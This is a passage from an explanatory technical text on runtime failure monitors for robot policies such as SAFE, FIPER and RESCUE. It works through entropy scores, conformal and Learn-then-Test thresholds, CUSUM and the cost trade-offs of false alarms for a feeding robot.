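The check on plans relies on the way many recent robot policies work. They start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of movements, so they can produce many different plans for the same situation. FIPER samples a batch of these plans and calculates their entropy, a measure of how widely they are scattered. Variance is a more familiar measure of scatter, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose a cup stands between the bowl and the user, and the policy produces ten plans:

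- If five plans pass 9 cm to the left of the cup's centre and five pass 9 cm to the right, the variance is 81. The policy has two clear options and either will do.
- If the ten plans are spread evenly in 2 cm steps from 9 cm left to 9 cm right, the variance is only 33, even though several plans go through the cup.

To calculate the entropy, the monitor sorts the plans into bins, which are 2 cm wide in this example. The entropy is 1 bit if the plans are split equally between two bins, and 3.3 bits if ten plans each fall in a different bin. A monitor that uses entropy therefore flags the dangerous case, whereas one that uses variance would flag the harmless one.

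FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, because one odd image rarely ruins a run. The researchers tested it on five tasks, three in simulation and two on real robots, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They made some runs harder by changing, for example, the size of blocks or the starting position of the rope. FIPER needs just 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and no examples of failure.

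| When the monitor raises an alarm | Failed runs caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high, stricter thresholds | 72% | 16% | 47% of the maximum run length |
| Both scores are high, looser thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high, looser thresholds | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring both signs removes most of the false alarms, but even the strictest setting in the table interrupts about one successful run in six, and the looser thresholds interrupt more than one in three. At that higher rate, a person who eats 75 spoonfuls a day would get about 26 false alarms. Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either sign when a failure could endanger people. With the looser thresholds, however, that alarm goes off near the start of almost every run, so it gives the supervisor no information.

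The results also varied by task, so a monitor tested on one household task may do much worse on another. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, was 96% for pushing the chair and 66% for sorting blocks into boxes.

As the misplaced butter in *RESETTLE* showed, a policy can also fail while its plans agree. *SAFE* (2025), a study of monitors for general-purpose robots, tested one that compares each new batch of plans with the previous batch. On tasks outside the training set, this monitor had an AUROC of 85% with one robot policy, π0-FAST, and 48% with a related policy, π0. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) examined failed runs of both policies and found a likely reason. π0-FAST tended to swing the arm about, which makes successive plans inconsistent. π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans stayed much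 the same while the task was failing. FIPER has the same weakness by design, because it raises no alarm while plans are steady, however strange the scene is.

Sampling many plans also takes time. In the SAFE tests, generating ten plans instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, which matters for a robot that has to react to a person.

### Learning from failures as well as successes

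The policies in these tests are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl" into robot arm movements. They can attempt tasks they were never trained on, but their success rates fall from 80–90% on familiar tasks to 30–60% on new ones. A monitor that treats every new task as an anomaly would be useless for such a robot.

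SAFE trains a small network, called a classifier, to tell failed runs from successful ones using the policy's hidden state, the numbers in its last layer before they are converted into a movement. When the researchers plotted these hidden states, those from failing runs clustered in the same region even when the tasks were different. In one example, the hidden state moved into this region when the robot dropped a pot it had been carrying normally. If failures cluster this way in general, a monitor trained on failures with pots could recognise a failure with a spoon.

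Averaged over four simulated test sets, the simpler version of SAFE had an AUROC of 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on unseen ones. Mahalanobis distance fell from 80% on familiar tasks to 67% on unseen ones, and the best distance method fell from 81% to 74%. The classifier therefore had a clear advantage on unseen tasks but practically none on familiar ones. The comparison was fair to the distance methods, because the researchers gave them failed runs too and scored each state by whether it was closer to the successes or the failures. SAFE takes less than a millisecond per step, so it does not slow the robot down.

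SAFE's training labels record only whether each run succeeded, so every moment of a failed run counts as failure, even if the robot did everything right for the first half minute. Two successors from 2026 address this problem in different ways.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group from the one that built the feeding robot, keeps the simple labels but changes what the network has to learn. The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful run, wherever in each run those scores occur. The network also has to find the point in each failed run where the score jumps most, and keep the average score higher after that point than before it. Nobody has to mark when the failure began. The table shows balanced accuracy on familiar tasks and then on unseen tasks, with thresholds set to allow false alarms in about 15–25% of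 successful runs.

| Monitor | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, simulated | Real robot, cubes | Real robot, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.0% → 51.3% | 78.8% → 63.4% | 68.3% → 68.1% | 77.9% → 63.0% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 82.3% → 77.5% | 87.0% → 80.1% | 99.2% → 79.7% | 78.4% → 87.8% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 85.2% → 83.4% | 88.5% → 89.2% | 96.6% → 91.4% | 96.8% → 97.2% |

Hide-and-Seek holds up best on unseen tasks, while Mahalanobis distance falls to the level of guessing with OpenVLA, another robot policy. But some of the differences probably come from which tasks happened to be in the test. SAFE, for example, did better on unseen kitchen tasks than on familiar ones, the opposite of what one would expect. On another simulated test set, Hide-and-Seek reached only 71% on unseen tasks, and one of the distance methods reached 70%.

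The same paper compares Hide-and-Seek with a general vision-language model that watched the video and judged at each step whether the robot was failing. That model reached 71% balanced accuracy and took 2.3 seconds per step, while Hide-and-Seek reached 84% and took a thousandth of a second. The vision-language model was fairly small, with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one may judge better, but a two-second delay is already too long when a robot is moving a spoon towards someone's face.

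Ma and colleagues used the more laborious method for FailureSpot, in which people marked the moment each failure began. To save work, the researchers first trained the monitor on clues that could be detected automatically, such as abrupt changes of plan or unusually small or large movements. People then labelled only the runs the monitor was least certain about, up to 15% of the total. The researchers trained the monitor on three tasks and tested it on seven others. On the unseen tasks, the better version of FailureSpot had a moment-by-moment AUROC of 90.5% with π0 and 85.8% with π0-FAST, compared with 76.6% and 81.9% for the simpler version of SAFE.

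None of the monitors generalised well with OpenVLA. On unseen tasks, FailureSpot's AUROC for whole runs was 50% or 56%, depending on the version, and SAFE's was 55% or 57%. SAFE's own paper reports 72% and 73% with OpenVLA on the same set of ten tasks, probably because its researchers trained on seven of the tasks, while Ma and colleagues trained on only three. If so, a home robot's monitor would need failed runs from a wide range of household tasks. Someone would have to collect those failures without hurting anyone, which is a real obstacle for robots that feed people. FIPER's designers did without failure data partly because producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and partly because robots can fail in too many ways to collect labelled examples of them all.

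### How early the alarm comes

All three classifiers produce a score at every step, so they can raise an alarm before the run is over. The SAFE researchers marked by hand when each failed run went wrong and found that their monitor could detect failures accurately and early, potentially before they happened. Hide-and-Seek's alarms came close to the start of the failure, which an AI model had marked on the videos. At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's alarms came on average shortly before people judged that the failure had begun.

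These averages are weaker evidence than they seem. If half the alarms come far too early and half far too late, the average alarm time can still match the start of the failure. An alarm at a harmless wobble also counts as a correct early warning if the run later fails for some other reason. The share of failures with at least, say, five seconds of warning would be more useful to a person who has to intervene.

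The papers also report detection time as a fraction of the run. If a robot arm takes 40 seconds to deliver a spoonful of food, FIPER's average of 30% would mean detection after 12 seconds. That is early enough if the danger comes when the spoon reaches the mouth, but too late if the arm has already knocked over a hot drink on its way to the bowl.

### When something new is harmless

The red scarf from the start of this section would affect the monitors differently.

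| The monitor compares the agent with | Likely response to the scarf | Failure it is most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted policy | Silence if both policies ignore the scarf | A mistake that both policies make |
| Successful runs | An alarm if the scarf shifts the features or signals far enough | A bad run that resembles good ones |
| Its own alternative plans, plus successful runs | Silence as long as the plans agree | A wrong plan that the policy produces consistently |
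| Labelled successes and failures | Silence unless the hidden state resembles past failures | A kind of failure absent from the training data |

If the trusted policy's training didn't include scarves either, the policy may choose a poor action, and comparing the agent's action with that one is then weak evidence of whether the agent is behaving well.

The evidence against pure distance methods is fairly strong. Römer and colleagues tested one that grouped observations from successful runs into clusters and measured each new observation's distance from the nearest cluster. It raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs. They also sorted their test runs by whether they had changed the conditions and whether the robot succeeded. Both of FIPER's scores were lower, on average, for successes under changed conditions than for failures under familiar ones, as a useful monitor requires. But the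 gap was smaller for the scores based on actions, and we can learn little from an average about the individual runs that set off false alarms.

The tests on unseen tasks only indirectly measure how often the classifiers raise alarms about harmless novelty. An unseen task has new objects and a new instruction, and it includes failures as well as successes, so a drop in accuracy may come from alarms about harmless novelty, missed failures or both. A direct test would take a task the robot performs well, change only the user's clothes or the lighting, and count the alarms.

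In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm reach for a door handle while a monitor compared each image from its wrist camera with the most similar image from normal runs. If the difference was too large, the robot paused, then tried a small random movement, and finally went back to a new starting position. The monitor could respond to a person blocking the view or an object covering the handle without having seen either before. The monitor and the recovery steps together raised the robot's success rate when things went wrong. The main drawback was that the robot sometimes began to recover when it could have carried on. This delays a robot at a door by a few seconds, but a person using a feeding robot would have to wait for their food each time with the spoon in front of their mouth.

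## How is the alarm threshold set?

A builder can set the threshold by assigning a weight to false alarms and another to misses, then balancing the two. The builder can also choose a false alarm rate that people will tolerate and find the threshold that produces it on recordings of successful runs. Most robot monitors use the second method because it doesn't require people to agree on how much weight to give an injury.

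### Weighing the two errors

Suppose the readings so far put the probability of a deviation at q. An alarm is a mistake if the run is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Silence is a mistake if the run contains a deviation, so its expected cost is q × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when q × C_miss is at least (1 − q) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

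q ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is a 1/21, or 4.8%, probability of failure. The feeding robot should then stop the spoon even when the spoonful has a 95% chance of being fine.

Most anomaly scores aren't probabilities, so a second form of the rule is often handier. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a given score occurs in runs with a deviation than in sound runs. If p is the share of all runs that contain a deviation, the monitor should raise an alarm when:

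likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − p)/p × C_FA/C_miss

With p = 1% and the same costs, this is 99 × 1/20 = 4.95. The two forms agree. Before any readings, the odds of a deviation are 1 to 99, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.95 raises them to 1 to 20, a probability of 4.8%.

This standard is hard for current monitors to meet. At its stricter setting, Römer and colleagues' robot monitor caught 72% of failed runs and interrupted 16% of successful ones, so its alarms were 4.5 times as common in failed runs, just short of the required 4.95. In 1,000 runs with 10 failures, it would raise about 158 false alarms and miss 2.8 failures on average. If each miss counts as 20 false alarms, the total is equivalent to 214 false alarms, compared with 200 without a monitor. If each miss counted as 100 false alarms, the monitor would be well worth having, with a total of 438 compared with 1,000 without it.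 Both comparisons assume that every correct alarm prevents the harm completely.

### Disputed costs and uncertain probabilities

The result depends heavily on the cost ratio, as this table shows for p = 1%.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Probability threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 19.8 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 4.95 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.99 |

In the last row the ratio is below 1, so the robot should stop unless the readings are evidence that the run is sound. Someone who weighs the costs this way probably shouldn't let the robot work unattended.

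People disagree about the ratio partly because different people bear the consequences. The user has to wait when the spoon stops, the caregiver has to come in from another room, and the manufacturer may be liable for an injury. A user who has waited years to eat without help may accept more risk than the caregiver would accept for them. There is also no natural unit for comparing the harm of a cut lip with that of a cold meal.

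The probability p is hard to estimate because deviations are rare. A robot that deviates in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without deviating, so a clean trial of that length is only weak evidence of a lower rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, the likelihood ratio needed for an alarm would rise from 4.95 to about 50.

The monitor's probabilities may also be wrong. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of robot monitors' predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. On a real robot arm attempting unseen tasks, the version of *SAFE* that remembers earlier steps scored 0.288, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%.

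The usual way to train such a monitor is to push each step's prediction towards the final outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead pushed each prediction towards the next one, and only the last towards the outcome. This technique, temporal-difference learning, comes from reinforcement learning, where agents use it to estimate future rewards. It lowered the Brier score on the unseen tasks from 0.288 to 0.215 and raised the AUROC from 57% to 68%.

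A simpler network that looks at one step at a time had a slightly better Brier score (0.229, down from 0.248) but a lower AUROC (51%, down from 59%). A monitor can get a passable Brier score by predicting close to the average success rate for every run, but those predictions don't help decide which runs to stop.

Even an accurate failure probability needs correcting before use in a home if runs fail there at a different rate than in the recorded data. The robot arm recordings contain 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, a 50% failure rate. At that rate, a likelihood ratio of 4.95 corresponds to a predicted failure probability of 83%. In a home where 1% of runs fail, the same ratio gives a probability of 4.8%. A builder who set the threshold at 4.8% without this correction would get alarms on very weak evidence.

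### Thresholds from successful runs

Conformal prediction avoids both the costs and the probabilities. The builder chooses α, the largest acceptable false-alarm rate, and records n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor. These are the calibration runs. For each one, the builder notes the highest anomaly score at any point in the run, then sorts these maximum scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position

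⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 calibration runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. With 19 runs, it is the 19th smallest, which is the highest score of all.

This works because, if a new successful run is no different in kind from the 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold, which is the 5% the builder asked for. This holds however the scores are distributed, even if the monitor is bad.

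It does need exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the runs, old and new, is equally likely. Independent runs under constant conditions are exchangeable, but runs from before and after a software update usually aren't, nor are runs with a user whose tremor is getting worse.

The maximum matters because a monitor checks its score many times in a run. If a builder set the threshold so that 5% of individual readings exceeded it, a run with 40 independent readings would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of at least one false alarm. Successive readings tend to be similar, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5%.

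α limits only the false-alarm rate. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence" of 1 − α, which could be misread to mean that 95% of alarms are correct when α is 5%. In the invented table of spoonfuls, the false-alarm rate was 6%, but precision was only 41%.

### Forty runs a day

Suppose a household robot completes 40 runs a day, nearly all of them without problems. At α = 5%, it will raise about two false alarms a day. If the caregiver is willing to answer only one false alarm a month, α has to be about 1/1,200, because the robot completes 1,200 runs in 30 days.

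The builder then needs at least 1,199 successful calibration runs. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and no finite threshold can provide the guarantee. A limit of one false alarm in N runs requires at least N − 1 calibration runs. Here that takes a month of recording in the same home, with someone checking that each run really succeeded. The month's highest score would then become the threshold, so one odd run that the checker wrongly accepted could make the monitor far less sensitive.

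Robot studies use much smaller sets. Römer and colleagues used 10 successful runs for each real task, which is too few to set α below 1/11, or about 9%. At that rate, this home would have three or four false alarms a day.

### Protection against an unlucky calibration set

The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the builder might have recorded, so any one set can give a threshold that is too low. With 19 calibration runs and α = 5%, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. If a company calibrated robots separately in many homes, about one home in seven would have more than four false alarms a day, although the average across homes would be two.

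Learn-then-Test is a calibration method that deals with this. The builder chooses a limit α on the false-alarm rate and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it. For each candidate threshold, the builder starts with the hypothesis that its false-alarm rate is above α, and keeps the threshold only if the calibration runs make that hypothesis implausible.

Suppose the builder has 100 successful runs, with α = 5% and δ = 10%. The test starts with the highest threshold and works down.

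| Threshold | False alarms in 100 runs | Chance of so few if the true rate were 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.6% | Keep |
| 8 | 1 | 3.7% | Keep |
| 7 | 2 | 11.8% | Stop |

The builder uses 8, the lowest threshold that passed, because a lower threshold catches more deviations. Testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first one that fails keeps the overall chance of a mistake below 10%. A builder who tested many thresholds without a fixed order and then chose one would need a stricter test for each.

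The extra protection takes more data. To show with 90% confidence that the household robot raises at most one false alarm a month, the builder would need about 2,760 sound runs with no alarms, or ten weeks of recording. The method can also limit other kinds of error, including missed deviations, if the builder has recorded enough of them. *CURA*, the monitor for desktop agents, combines Learn-then-Test with CUSUM, a method for adding up evidence.

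### Thresholds that change during the run

The 2017 feeding monitor allowed for regular rises and falls in the score by predicting its normal value at each point. Many newer robot monitors use a time-varying band, which is a separate threshold for each moment of the run. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe how to build one:

1. Split the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. In the first group, work out the average score at each time step. Then set aside the most extreme runs, roughly a share α of the group, and find the largest remaining distance from the average at each step. This distance is the normal spread at that moment.
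3. For each run in the second group, find the point where the score rose furthest above the average, measured in units of the normal spread.
4. Find the value h that a share 1 − α of the runs in the second group never exceed. The threshold at each moment is the average plus h times the spread.

Suppose h is 2. Ten seconds into feeding a spoonful, while the arm is moving through empty air, the average score is 1 and the spread is 0.5, so the threshold is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. At 35 seconds, when the spoon touches the lips, the average is 4 and the spread is 1, so the threshold is 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. A score of 3 therefore sets off an alarm at 10 seconds but not at 35.

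Because step 3 uses the worst moment of each run, the guarantee covers the whole run. Splitting the calibration set leaves fewer runs to set h, which raises the smallest α they can support. If only half of 38 runs are available, that minimum is 1/20.

The band also assumes that each stage of the task happens at about the same time in every run. If the user turns to talk to someone and the spoon reaches their lips at 45 seconds instead of 35, the monitor will compare a normal contact score with the threshold for a later part of the run. A builder could avoid this by tying the band to the stage of the task (scooping, approaching, in the mouth) instead of to elapsed time.

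Römer and colleagues' monitor has a separate band for each of its two scores and raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their bands. It therefore can't raise alarms more often than either score exceeds its own band, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

### Evidence that builds up slowly

Some deviations never produce one striking score. A spoon may press slightly too hard for several seconds, or a controller may give slightly too much insulin every night. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that adds up such small signs. At each step it takes the previous total, adds the new score S, subtracts an allowance k, and resets the total to zero if it has gone negative:

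W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − k)

The allowance k should be higher than a typical normal score and lower than a typical score during a deviation. The example below uses k = 0.5.

| Step | Score S | S − k | Total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

With a threshold of 2, the alarm goes off at step 5, even though no single score reaches 2. The low score at step 4 reduces the total without wiping out the earlier evidence.

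Resetting the total to zero stops a long run of low scores from hiding a later problem. Without the reset, 100 steps with a score of 0.2 would bring the total down to −30. If the scores then rose to 1.4, the total would take 34 steps to get back above zero.

One version of *SAFE* also adds up its scores, but it subtracts no allowance, so its total can only rise. A slow but successful run therefore ends with a higher total than a quick one, and the monitor uses its time-varying band to account for this. Römer and colleagues avoid the problem by using a sliding window, which drops old scores.

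An even simpler method is a persistence window, where the monitor raises an alarm only if the score stays above the threshold for a set number of steps, such as three in a row. This filters out single bad readings, but it delays every alarm, and one good reading restarts the count. With a threshold of 1, the scores in the table would never trigger a three-in-a-row alarm because they dip at step 4. A rule requiring two of the last three scores to be above the threshold would trigger an alarm at step 3.

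CUSUM can also work across runs, which suits gradual drift. Suppose an insulin controller's total night-time dose is usually 0.8 standard deviations above what the approved version would have given. No single night looks unusual, but with k = 0.5 the CUSUM total grows by about 0.3 a night and passes a threshold of 4 on the 14th night.

CUSUM totals and windowed sums are anomaly scores, so a builder can set their thresholds with conformal prediction or Learn-then-Test. The builder has to choose k or the window length before setting the threshold, because trying several values on the calibration runs and keeping the one that gives the lowest threshold would break the guarantee.

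### Separate thresholds for warning, pausing and stopping

A monitor can warn the user with a light, pause the arm, or end the run and wait for a caregiver. A stronger response prevents more harm but is more disruptive when nothing was wrong, so each response needs its own threshold.

The cost rule extends to this case by comparing each response with the next weaker one. The threshold for choosing the stronger response is the extra cost it adds to a false alarm, divided by the sum of that extra cost and the extra harm it prevents. The figures below are invented, with the harm from an unanswered deviation set at 100.

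| Response | Cost if the run is sound | Harm prevented if it is not | Use when the probability of a deviation is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 1 | 40 | 1/(1 + 40) = 2.4% |
| Pause | 4 | 70 | 3/(3 + 30) = 9.1% |
| Stop | 20 | 95 | 16/(16 + 25) = 39% |

The stop threshold is high because a pause already prevents most of the harm. If pausing would do little good, such as when the spoon is already in a choking person's mouth, the robot should move to a stronger response much sooner.

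A builder who has only successful runs can choose a different α for each response. In the home with 40 runs a day, the builder might accept a mistaken warning light twice a day (α = 5%) but a mistaken call to the caregiver only once a month (α = 1/1,200). The warning light would need only 19 calibration runs, so it could start on the first day, long before the builder had enough data for the caregiver call.

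### The guarantee leaves out misses

Conformal prediction limits false alarms but not misses, because it calibrates the threshold using only successful runs. With α = 5%, a monitor that scores runs at random would raise a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, as required, but it would also catch only 5% of deviations.

A builder with recorded deviations could apply the method to them instead, setting a threshold that at least 95% of deviations exceed in time. This would require at least 19 deviations of the kind that will occur in use, and it would not limit the false-alarm rate. A single threshold can keep both missed deviations and false alarms within their limits only if the monitor's scores separate sound runs from deviations well enough.

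### What happens when conditions change

The limit on false alarms is also no longer guaranteed when new runs differ from the calibration runs. *SAFE* set its bands on familiar tasks and then tested them on unseen ones, so the guarantee did not strictly cover its main test. The same problem arises in homes whenever someone moves the furniture or buys a new bowl.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make thresholds more reliable under such changes. They added distracting objects to ordinary robot tasks or reworded the instructions, then ran the robot policy again. They used these altered runs both to train a SAFE-type monitor and to set its threshold. For the main simulated test, they used 2,406 runs under changed conditions, and the π0 policy failed 35.7% of them.

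The results show that the false-alarm rate can drift far from its target. The researchers report F1, a single number that is high only when precision and recall are both high. At α = 5%, SAFE had an F1 of 0.845 with π0 and caught practically every failure, which implies a precision of about 73%. In 1,000 runs, that would be 357 correct alarms and about 131 false ones among 643 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of roughly 20% instead of 5%. The same calculation gives about 10% for SAFECAST, whose F1 was 0.914. In the home with 40 runs a day, SAFE would raise eight false alarms a day and SAFECAST four, when the builder had planned for two.

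On a real robot arm with the same policy, the monitors instead missed most failures. SAFE's F1 at α = 5% was 0.153. About 58% of the test runs were failures, so this F1 means that SAFE caught roughly 8–14% of the failures. SAFECAST's F1 of 0.244 corresponds to about 14–24%. With π0-FAST on the same arm, the F1 values were much higher, at 0.594 and 0.641, so a result for one policy is of little use for predicting the result for another.

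The real-robot figures for π0 are a poor test of the guarantee because the ordinary calibration set contained only 14 successful runs. At α = 5%, the conformal formula sets the threshold at the 15th smallest score, which does not exist in a set of 14. Applied strictly, the formula would have produced a monitor that never raised an alarm.

Training on altered runs helped more than calibrating on them at this setting. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that using the altered runs only for training raised F1 on the real arm from 0.153 to 0.413, while using them only to set the threshold lowered it to 0.128. A likely reason for the drop is that successful runs in cluttered scenes have higher scores, so including them raises the threshold and more failures go undetected. A broader calibration set can therefore bring the false-alarm rate back towards its target but increase the number of missed failures.

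With π0 on the real arm, no version of the monitor had a higher F1 score, at any α tested, than the 0.732 that comes from raising an alarm on every run. This is partly because F1 does not count successful runs that are correctly left unflagged, so constant alarms score well when most runs fail. In this test 58% of runs failed, a rate too high for a household robot in actual use.

More variety did not reliably help either. In further simulated tests, the researchers added changes in lighting, table colour and grammar, and this larger mixture generally did worse than one with only distracting objects and reworded instructions. They acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes they did not include.

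A bigger change can make the scores almost meaningless. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a monitor on simulated tasks, then used it without retraining on a different kind of robot arm, a real one running a version of the same policy. The monitor's AUROC was 54%, compared with 73% for a monitor trained on that arm's own runs, and its Brier score was 0.413, much worse than always predicting 50%. Recalibrating the threshold on the new arm could have fixed the false-alarm rate, but it would not have made the monitor better at telling good runs from bad.

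A caregiver can notice when false alarms exceed their limit. If a monitor with α = 5% raises eight false alarms in a day of 40 runs, that day is enough to show that the threshold needs resetting, because the chance of so many at a true rate of 5% is less than one in a thousand. Misses produce no alarms to count, so to find a rise in them, someone has to review a sample of the runs in which the monitor raised no alarm.

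## When is interrupting the agent worth it, and what happens while a person is being reached?

The cost calculations for thresholds assumed that every correct alarm prevents the harm completely. Real alarms often don't, because they may come too late or the only available response may do more harm than it prevents. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues designed RESCUE to measure both problems by returning simulated robot arms to the same moment and trying different responses.

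### Replaying one moment with different responses

After someone stops a real robot, nobody can find out whether it would have succeeded if left alone. In a simulator, researchers can save the full state of the robot and its policy, then return to it as often as they like. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 8 or 10 steps in runs of up to 220 steps. From thousands of these checkpoints they ran the simulation onwards several times under each of two responses:

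- **Continue:** the policy carries on as before.
- **Scripted recovery:** the arm freezes, puts down anything it is gripping, pulls back and settles, which takes 20 or 30 steps. The policy then takes over again.

Small random disturbances to the arm made each continuation slightly different, so a continuation from a checkpoint in a failed run could still succeed. Two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, made 1,562 original runs, of which 262 failed. The researchers generated 128,340 continuations.

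They used the continuations to find each failed run's recoverability horizon, the latest checkpoint at which at least one available response has at least an even chance of completing the task in the time left. Each checkpoint got four continuations at first, and borderline ones got 16. The estimates were deliberately cautious, so two successes out of four did not count as an even chance. In one failed run, step 48 still qualified but step 56 did not.

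In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of them had a checkpoint from which the policy was likely to recover by continuing, and the median horizon for those was step 44. With scripted recovery, the number rose to 33. One more run was recoverable only by continuing, which brings the total to 34. The other 32 had no checkpoint from which either response was likely to work.

In the 13 runs that both methods could recover, scripted recovery also gave more time, moving the horizon later by a median of 40 steps, although it moved the horizon earlier in two of them. With π0.5 it gave no overall gain, since each method could recover 25 of 55 failures. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by disturbing its movements more strongly, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 at one level of disturbance, and from 51 to 41 out of 87 at a higher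 one. A recovery routine that works for one robot therefore needs to be tested again on another.

The horizon, the last chance to save the run, often passed before an onlooker would have noticed anything. When the robot dropped the object, the horizon for continuing had passed a median of 34 steps earlier. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for a while, caught 88% of the failures. But its correct alarms came at step 133 on average, long after the median horizon of step 44 for continuing or step 64 for scripted recovery.

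That comparison makes the monitor look worse than it is. In these runs, the last chance to intervene comes so early that an alarm at a random moment would also be too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so lateness alone is weak evidence against a monitor.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

A third response is to stop the run, reset the scene and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated its value from records of ordinary runs. They assigned a penalty of 1 to each reset and 0.1 to the time a typical successful run takes.

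If a run is going to fail, someone will have to reset the robot anyway, so stopping early saves only the remaining time. If the run was going to succeed, stopping it adds a needless reset and another attempt. The break-even false-alarm rate, f*, is the rate at which these costs and savings cancel out:

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never)

The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT and the monitor that looks for a lack of movement.

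| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 13.72% |
| d | Share of failures that set off an alarm | 87.9% |
| c | Cost of one step (0.1 divided by the 97 steps of a typical success) | 0.00103 |
| T_f | Length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| t_d | Average time of a correct alarm | Step 133 |
| Δ | Cost of a needless reset, less the time saved by cutting the run short | 0.944 |
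| C_never | Average cost of completing a task if nobody ever intervenes | 0.297 |

In 1,000 runs, 137 fail and the monitor stops about 121 of them, each 87 steps early. Each early stop saves the equivalent of 0.09 resets, for a total of 10.8. Each false alarm wastes the equivalent of 0.944 + 0.297 = 1.24 resets. The total saving offsets 8.7 false alarms among the 863 successful runs, a rate of 1.01%.

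The researchers had set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the actual rate on new runs was 7.25%. The roughly 63 false alarms led to 78 resets, for a net loss of 67 resets, or 0.084 for each of the 800 completed runs. With π0.5, the gap between the break-even rate (0.45%) and the actual rate (7.04%) was wider.

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a low false-alarm rate to be worth using. It would save all 220 steps, or 0.227 resets, per failure, and would break even at a false-alarm rate of 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5, depending on when the false alarms came. The limit is low because most runs succeed and because time counts for little compared with a reset in this model. Raising the value of a typical run's time from 0.1 to 0.5 resets reduced the monitor's loss but did not turn it into a gain.

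### Accurate monitors that cost more than they saved

The researchers then tested whether a builder could have noticed this problem from ordinary measures of accuracy. They evaluated five monitors on up to four sets of runs, for 15 combinations in total, and applied five criteria to each combination. Three criteria were versions of AUROC, one rewarded early detection, and one checked whether alarms came before the recoverability horizon. The monitors passed 61 of these 75 checks, but stopping and resetting at each alarm did not cost less than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations. The checks overlap heavily, so the counts describe these monitors and are not the results of 75 independent tests.

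Part of the explanation is that every failed run in the experiment ended by running out of time. Failed runs were therefore always the longest, and a score that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC. When only the early part of each run was used, the lack-of-movement monitor's AUROC fell from 98% to 64%.

Another monitor, modelled on *SAFE*, ranked failures well, but a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate produced 26.5% on new tasks. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every run still going at step 168 cost only 0.004 resets more per task than never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost directly, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test runs.

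Under the harder condition of weakened policies, the *SAFE*-type monitor did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The best result, a saving of 0.043 resets per task, came where 34% of runs failed. Sending the same alarms to scripted recovery instead of a full reset made the added overhead 3 to 13 times smaller, although still not reliably below zero.

### Adding injury to the calculation

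This cost model includes time and resets but not injury or damage, and the robots were simulated, so the break-even rate would be different in a home or hospital ward. One way to adapt the formula is to add H, the average harm that a correct alarm prevents, to the value of the time the alarm saves.

Suppose 1% of spoonfuls fail and the monitor otherwise performs as in the table. If only time counts, the break-even false-alarm rate is about 0.08%, or one needless stop in 1,300 good spoonfuls. If each correct alarm also prevents harm equal to 10 resets, the rate rises to about 7.7%. False alarms can also do harm, for example by interrupting the delivery of a drug, which would lower the rate.

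### From the alarm to the person's action

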